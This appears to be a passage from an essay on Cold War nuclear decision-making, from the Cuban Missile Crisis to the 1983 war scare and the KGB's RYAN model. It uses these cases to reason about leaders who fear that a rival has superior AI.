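Fear of being disarmed did not lead either side to attack. Khrushchev told Novotný that a first strike could no longer knock out an opponent, because hidden and submarine-based missiles would survive. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962) records his horror at a letter from Castro urging him to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded Cuba. To Khrushchev, striking first looked almost as bad as being struck, and a leader who sees it that way should wait.

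The pressure for an early attack came mostly from the stronger side. Many of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites before they were ready. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, the air commander who would have led the attack, told Kennedy that even under ideal conditions bombing probably would not destroy all the known missiles. Kennedy chose the blockade. His brother Robert opposed the air strike because it resembled Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor and because the Soviet response might lead to nuclear war.

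Khrushchev also tightened control of his nuclear weapons as the danger grew. The Presidium considered letting its commander in Cuba use short-range nuclear weapons against an American landing. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, urged his colleagues to wait, to avoid giving the Americans grounds to use their own. Khrushchev then ordered the commander not to use any without Moscow's approval. By contrast, some teams in the hacking wargames delegated control of their nuclear forces when they feared that an enemy could disable them.

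His control was far from complete. Each of the four Soviet submarines near Cuba carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American sailors dropped small depth charges to force one of the submarines to surface. Its exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to arm the torpedo, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down.

### Whether Khrushchev was gambling to avoid a loss

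Prospect theory seems to fit the decision to send missiles to Cuba better than the other theories. Khrushchev could no longer bluff, had failed to move the West out of Berlin, and might lose Cuba. He then took a large risk that he could have avoided by waiting. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 75 to 125 intercontinental launchers by mid-1963, and a leader who expects to grow stronger has no preventive reason to act now.

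But if Khrushchev believed that the Americans would invade Cuba within a year, waiting was not safe, and the missiles could have been a reasonable gamble even if he had no special dislike of losses. *Prospect theory and the cuban missile crisis* (Haas, 2001) uses American and Soviet records to estimate the gains and losses that the leaders expected and the chances of success they saw, and tests prospect theory against expected utility theory. On the Soviet side, the chances are the hardest to recover, because the brief notes of the May meetings contain no estimate of how likely the Americans were to discover the missiles or go to war over them.

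Khrushchev's retreat is hard for the theory to explain. By 25 October he faced a certain loss if he withdrew and a gamble if he stood firm, and the theory predicts that people in that position will gamble. A defender of the theory could reply that people overweight a small chance of catastrophe, or that Khrushchev now counted the American promise as a gain. Both replies are plausible, but a theory that can explain the withdrawal as easily as the deployment is little help in predicting the next leader's choice.

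### Missiles are easier to count than judgement

Each side worried about how many missiles the other had. Satellite photographs settled that question four years after Sputnik, and Naftali argues that they let Kennedy say with confidence that Khrushchev was bluffing. A spy had already said so, but officials could have dismissed him as a liar or a double agent. A false belief about a rival's AI could last much longer, because satellite photographs could not disprove it.

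A government that is short of missiles can also build more, as Kennedy's did, or base the ones it has closer to its rival, as Khrushchev tried to do in Cuba. A leader who learns in the middle of a crisis that the rival's staff plans better has neither remedy.

The episode is even weaker evidence about the effects of speed. Khrushchev had days to hold meetings, dictate letters and change his terms, and he worried more about slow diplomatic messages than about quick American decisions. He also didn't expect Kennedy to outwit him. Naftali says that Khrushchev underestimated Kennedy and thought him weak, so he was confident in his own judgement despite having inferior weapons. A leader who believes that a rival has superior AI would instead fear being outwitted.

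The Americans did have one advantage comparable to better AI, their reconnaissance. Khrushchev knew about the U-2, and Gilpatric had told the world that the Iron Curtain could not hide his missiles. He still tried to deploy them in Cuba in secret. Soviet planners had hoped that palm trees would conceal them, an idea that Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok call a fiasco in an article excerpted by Bunk. A leader who believed that the rival could see everything would probably have announced the missiles or kept them at home.

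## Soviet fear of American technology and the war scare of 1983

By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons and had overcome the nuclear inferiority that Khrushchev tried to offset by placing missiles in Cuba. Its leaders then began to fear that American sensors, computers and fast, accurate missiles could make many of those weapons useless. This is the closest Cold War parallel to believing that a rival has better AI. In November 1983 some Soviet forces went on alert during a NATO exercise, and historians still argue about whether anyone in charge in Moscow thought an attack was coming.

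### What Soviet leaders feared

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, worried about conventional battles as well as nuclear ones. The United States was trying to link airborne radar, computers and guided missiles so that commanders could find tanks far behind the front and destroy them within minutes. Soviet officers called this combination a reconnaissance-strike complex. In May 1984 Ogarkov told the army newspaper Red Star that long-range precision weapons, drones and new electronic control systems could make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive, and so nearly as effective as nuclear weapons. The American journalist Leslie Gelb later recalled Ogarkov telling him that modern military power depended on computers, and that American children played with them while the Soviet Defence Ministry did not have them in every office.

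Ogarkov also campaigned in 1983 for higher military spending and urged industry to start preparing for war, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government kept the report secret until 2015, when the National Security Archive (2015), a non-governmental research group, won its release after a 12-year effort.

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles in flight. Yuri Andropov, who had run the KGB until 1982 and now led the Soviet Union, replied in Pravda that the idea might attract a layman but that the Americans wanted the ability to strike first. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) reconstructs the Soviet fear largely from the archives of Soviet allies. The fear was that new American missiles would destroy most of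 the Soviet nuclear force on the ground and the defences would stop whatever was left. The Soviet Union would then have lost its second-strike capability, as it would if a rival's AI could find every Soviet submarine. But the defences did not exist, and Reagan wrote in his diary that they might take 20 years or more.

The Pershing II missile threatened to leave Soviet leaders almost no time to decide how to respond to an attack. Between 1981 and 1983 the Soviet Union completed radars and satellites that gave it about 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the United States. NATO planned to start deploying Pershing IIs in West Germany at the end of 1983, and the Soviets calculated that these would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. In that time, at most three men, one of them gravely ill, would have had to agree on a response and send the order.

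Soviet analysts wrongly credited the Pershing II missile with a range of 2,500 kilometres. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from its planned bases. In October 1983 the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that the new missiles were meant for a "decapitation strike", according to a record published by the National Security Archive (2018).

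Soviet leaders did not think that superior technology would make the Americans decide more wisely. In January 1983 Andropov warned the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel that a drunken sergeant or a drug addict might be at the nuclear button, and claimed that the Americans had fired rockets at flocks of geese. He feared that unreliable people were in charge of superior machines. In one respect this is worse than believing that a rival has better AI, because a leader who thinks that the rival sees and judges clearly can at least expect not to be attacked by mistake.

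### The KGB's computer

Andropov had begun looking for signs of an attack while he still ran the KGB. In May 1981, with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev present, he told KGB officers that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The effort became known as Operation RYAN, from the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad collected signs of war, and in Moscow a computer model compared the two superpowers.

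Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from the board, which relied on secret informants and never saw the data. The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s, after telling the Politburo that it could no longer judge the balance of power without one. The model used about 40,000 weighted items, based on factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War, and about 200 KGB employees fed it new data. It scored the Soviet Union against the United States, whose combined economic, military and political power was fixed at 100. The experts thought that a score of 60 would make the Soviet Union safe from a first strike, though they preferred 70. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score was 45.

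Because the American value was fixed, any growth in American power appeared as Soviet decline. If Soviet power stayed the same and American power grew by a third, the Soviet score would fall from 60 to 45. Another 12.5 per cent of American growth would lower it to 40.

Such a score is also a poor guide to whether anyone will attack. A state with half its rival's economy can be safe if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. American simulations cited by the board suggest that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war aims required. That is still about 1,500 warheads, and no American president could have accepted retaliation on that scale in return for a successful first strike.

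The Soviet government, which feared falling behind in computers, was using a computer model to measure how far behind it was. The board repeats a claim, whose source is still secret, that the Soviet Union would have attacked within a few weeks of its score falling below 40. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made such a plan or that anyone had connected the model to the military's operational plans, and it could not tell how much the score influenced the leaders. It suspected that a single number appealed to them because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

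### How the rules produced alarming reports

In February 1983 the KGB ordered its offices in NATO countries to report every two weeks on preparations for a nuclear attack, whether or not they had learned anything new. Officers had to find out where governments would shelter in a war, how much blood was in storage and what church leaders were doing. Moscow later told the London office to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses too.

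The officers in London who worked on RYAN did not believe an attack was coming, but they sent Moscow what it wanted. When they forwarded a story about a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters praised it as especially interesting. In March 1984 they sent a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise they had read about in a British newspaper. KGB field reports normally left out specific sources, so readers in Moscow could not tell where the information came from. A CIA historical study (1997) concluded that the KGB dropped its usual caution in collecting this material and relied heavily on East German intelligence to meet the demand.

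Suppose an analyst in Moscow thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that NATO is preparing to attack, and that an alarming report is three times as likely to arrive if NATO is preparing than if it is not. Five independent reports should raise the chance to about 20 per cent. If all five come from the same newspaper story, they count as one, and the chance should be about 0.3 per cent. If officers send alarming reports whatever they see, because they are required to send something, the analyst should not change the estimate at all. Software that merges thousands of reports for a leader could count the same story many times unless it records where each report came from.

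Miles doubts that RYAN frightened anyone important in 1983. He found East German records in which the KGB and its allies were still arguing over which signs to count, and they did not settle on a final list of 292 until 1986. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the central decisions about the project had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, thought it a "burdensome waste of time". But the board believed that the model had been running since the 1970s. Both accounts could be right if the KGB had already built a model to score national power but was still designing the system to recognise an attack. It is hard to say more without the model's reports.

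### The autumn of 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. That spring, American naval aircraft had probably flown over a Soviet-held island in the Pacific during a mock bombing run, and Andropov had ordered his forces to shoot down later intruders. Kryuchkov told the East Germans that the Soviet side had been convinced the airliner was on a reconnaissance mission. Many former Soviet officials have described the shooting as the most dangerous moment of those years. Suspicion of the Americans probably contributed to the shooting, since the officers involved had been waiting for an intruder.

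On 26 September Soviet early-warning satellites signalled that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted this at once. Petrov later explained that the computer had shown only five missiles, and that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. He also distrusted the system, which was about a year old.

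Miles treats the incident as evidence that senior officers did not expect an attack, because officers who feared one would have questioned Petrov's judgement. This is reasonable evidence about the General Staff, but the incident is less reassuring about the warning system. Petrov's reasoning depended on the number of missiles, so if the same fault had shown 500, his reasoning would have suggested a real attack.

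Able Archer 83, the exercise at the centre of the dispute, ran from 7 to 11 November. NATO headquarters held it every year to rehearse releasing nuclear weapons. In the 1983 script, Soviet troops invaded West Germany, and NATO answered with limited nuclear strikes and then an all-out attack. Reagan and other senior officials stayed out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

The exercise had some new features. Headquarters used new message procedures and simulated moving their forces step by step from normal readiness to general alert. The National Security Archive (2013) found in declassified records that 170 flights under radio silence had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe for related exercises earlier that autumn. The KGB's February order had warned officers that a real attack would probably be disguised as manoeuvres or training.

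The board thought the Soviet bloc's military reacted on a larger scale than in any earlier year. Soviet air units suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. Commanders ordered ten-minute readiness around the clock and assigned priority targets.

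Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, recommended that American forces not raise their own readiness in response. The board concluded that the officers in charge had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet thinking might have changed. When Perroots retired in 1989, he wrote that the alert of one Soviet air army had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", and asked what might have happened if the Americans had started preparing their forces too. Two senior CIA officials conceded that another officer in his position might have recommended a precautionary alert, with serious consequences. The National Security Archive (2025) republished both documents after the State Department deleted them from its official history.

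### How frightened the leaders were

The evidence that Soviet leaders believed the United States was gaining the ability to strike first is much stronger than the evidence that they thought, in November 1983, that it was about to do so. People who argue about 1983 often confuse the two beliefs.

American analysts initially saw little real Soviet fear. In December 1983 the CIA judged that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a confrontation soon, according to a document from the National Security Archive. In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies formally estimated that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board, which interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, judged this estimate far too confident. It believed that at least some Soviet forces had been preparing to preempt or answer a NATO strike, and that the United States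 might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

The board complained partly that analysts had picked the most likely explanation, Soviet propaganda, without asking how much damage a mistake would do. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a nuclear rival is truly frightened, a president may need to act on that possibility and should at least know about it. The board admitted that it could not tell how frightened the Soviets were, and that the Americans had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

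Miles objects that most of the evidence for a near-disaster is Western, or comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. The East German military knew the exercise's script in advance and noted that the script did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. A spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order. At its first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, the Politburo discussed only domestic matters. Andropov was too ill to attend, but his absence had not stopped his colleagues from holding an emergency meeting after the airliner was lost.

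Miles's point about timing is less secure. He writes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the script reached the use of nuclear weapons. That would be a strange time for Soviet forces to relax if the exercise might be cover for a real attack. The board says only that the alert had apparently ended by 11 November. According to a press report posted by the National Security Archive, American photographs from 9 November showed fully armed Soviet fighters on alert at a base in East Germany.

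There is also some Soviet evidence of alarm. Viktor Yesin, then an officer in the missile forces, recalled that his unit went on combat alert during Able Archer and that Ogarkov was in the armed forces' protected command post at the climax of the exercise. Eight days after the exercise, Ustinov wrote in Pravda that NATO's manoeuvres were becoming hard to tell from real preparations for aggression, and a confidential General Staff journal repeated his warning the following February. But Ustinov's article was public, and the CIA's historical study found that the Kremlin exploited the scare at home. Yesin also said they knew NATO was holding an exercise, though they could not rule out a strike.

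The secrecy of the alert is better evidence, and it makes real worry more likely than a show of readiness. Miles thinks Moscow wanted partly to remind Washington that it was ready to respond, but a reminder works only if the other side notices it. The board points out that Soviet commanders ordered many of the measures in secret to avoid detection. Armies hide their preparations out of habit, so this does not prove that anyone expected an attack that week. Yesin's account is probably close to the truth for most of the officers involved, who took precautions against something they thought unlikely.

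### Why the fear led to neither war nor surrender

Soviet leaders mostly reacted by making their forces faster and harder to surprise. Before 1980, missile submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of an order, and by the mid-1980s they could launch within 20 minutes. Military procurement rose by 5 to 10 per cent in 1983. In the spring of 1984 the armed forces held the most comprehensive rehearsal for nuclear war that the Americans had ever detected, with 33 missile launches. The dead hand, which went on duty the following year, was part of the same effort.

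These leaders had a strong motive for preventive war. Advisers had persuaded Andropov that the Soviet Union would keep falling behind in economic power and science, and the KGB's score supported this view. The earlier calculation predicts that leaders will not start a war when the rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and they did not. In September 1983, when his public warnings were harshest, Ogarkov wrote that the victim of a first strike would always have enough weapons left to do unacceptable damage, so "only suicides" would try one. He was trying to deter the Americans, but his argument was equally a reason for Soviet patience.

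The episode is a weaker test of whether fear of imminent attack makes a leader strike first. The known scores never reached 40, and no document so far proves that any Soviet leader believed an attack was days away. Soviet leaders probably thought the chance of attack was well below the level at which striking first would have made sense. An American alert in November could have raised their estimate, so Perroots's restraint may have mattered as much as anything the Politburo thought.

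The Americans also did not make a demand and threaten war over it, so Soviet leaders had nothing to concede. But Andropov expected that kind of pressure eventually. In July 1981 he told the East German security minister that the Americans did not want to start a war but wanted enough superiority to put the Soviet Union in "check" and then "checkmate" without fighting, though he added that he might be wrong. This is almost exactly the argument for backing down before a rival with better AI, but Andropov refused to back down. When the first Pershing IIs arrived, he pulled his negotiators out of the arms talks in Geneva and vowed to keep them away until the missiles were gone.

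His successor, Konstantin Chernenko, dropped that condition in late 1984 and agreed to resume talks in January. The board suggests several reasons, including an economy that could not match the American build-up and a growing fear of American breakthroughs in space weapons. The Soviet lag in technology may therefore have led Moscow to make a small concession. By then, a year after Able Archer, the KGB was already losing interest in signs of a surprise attack.
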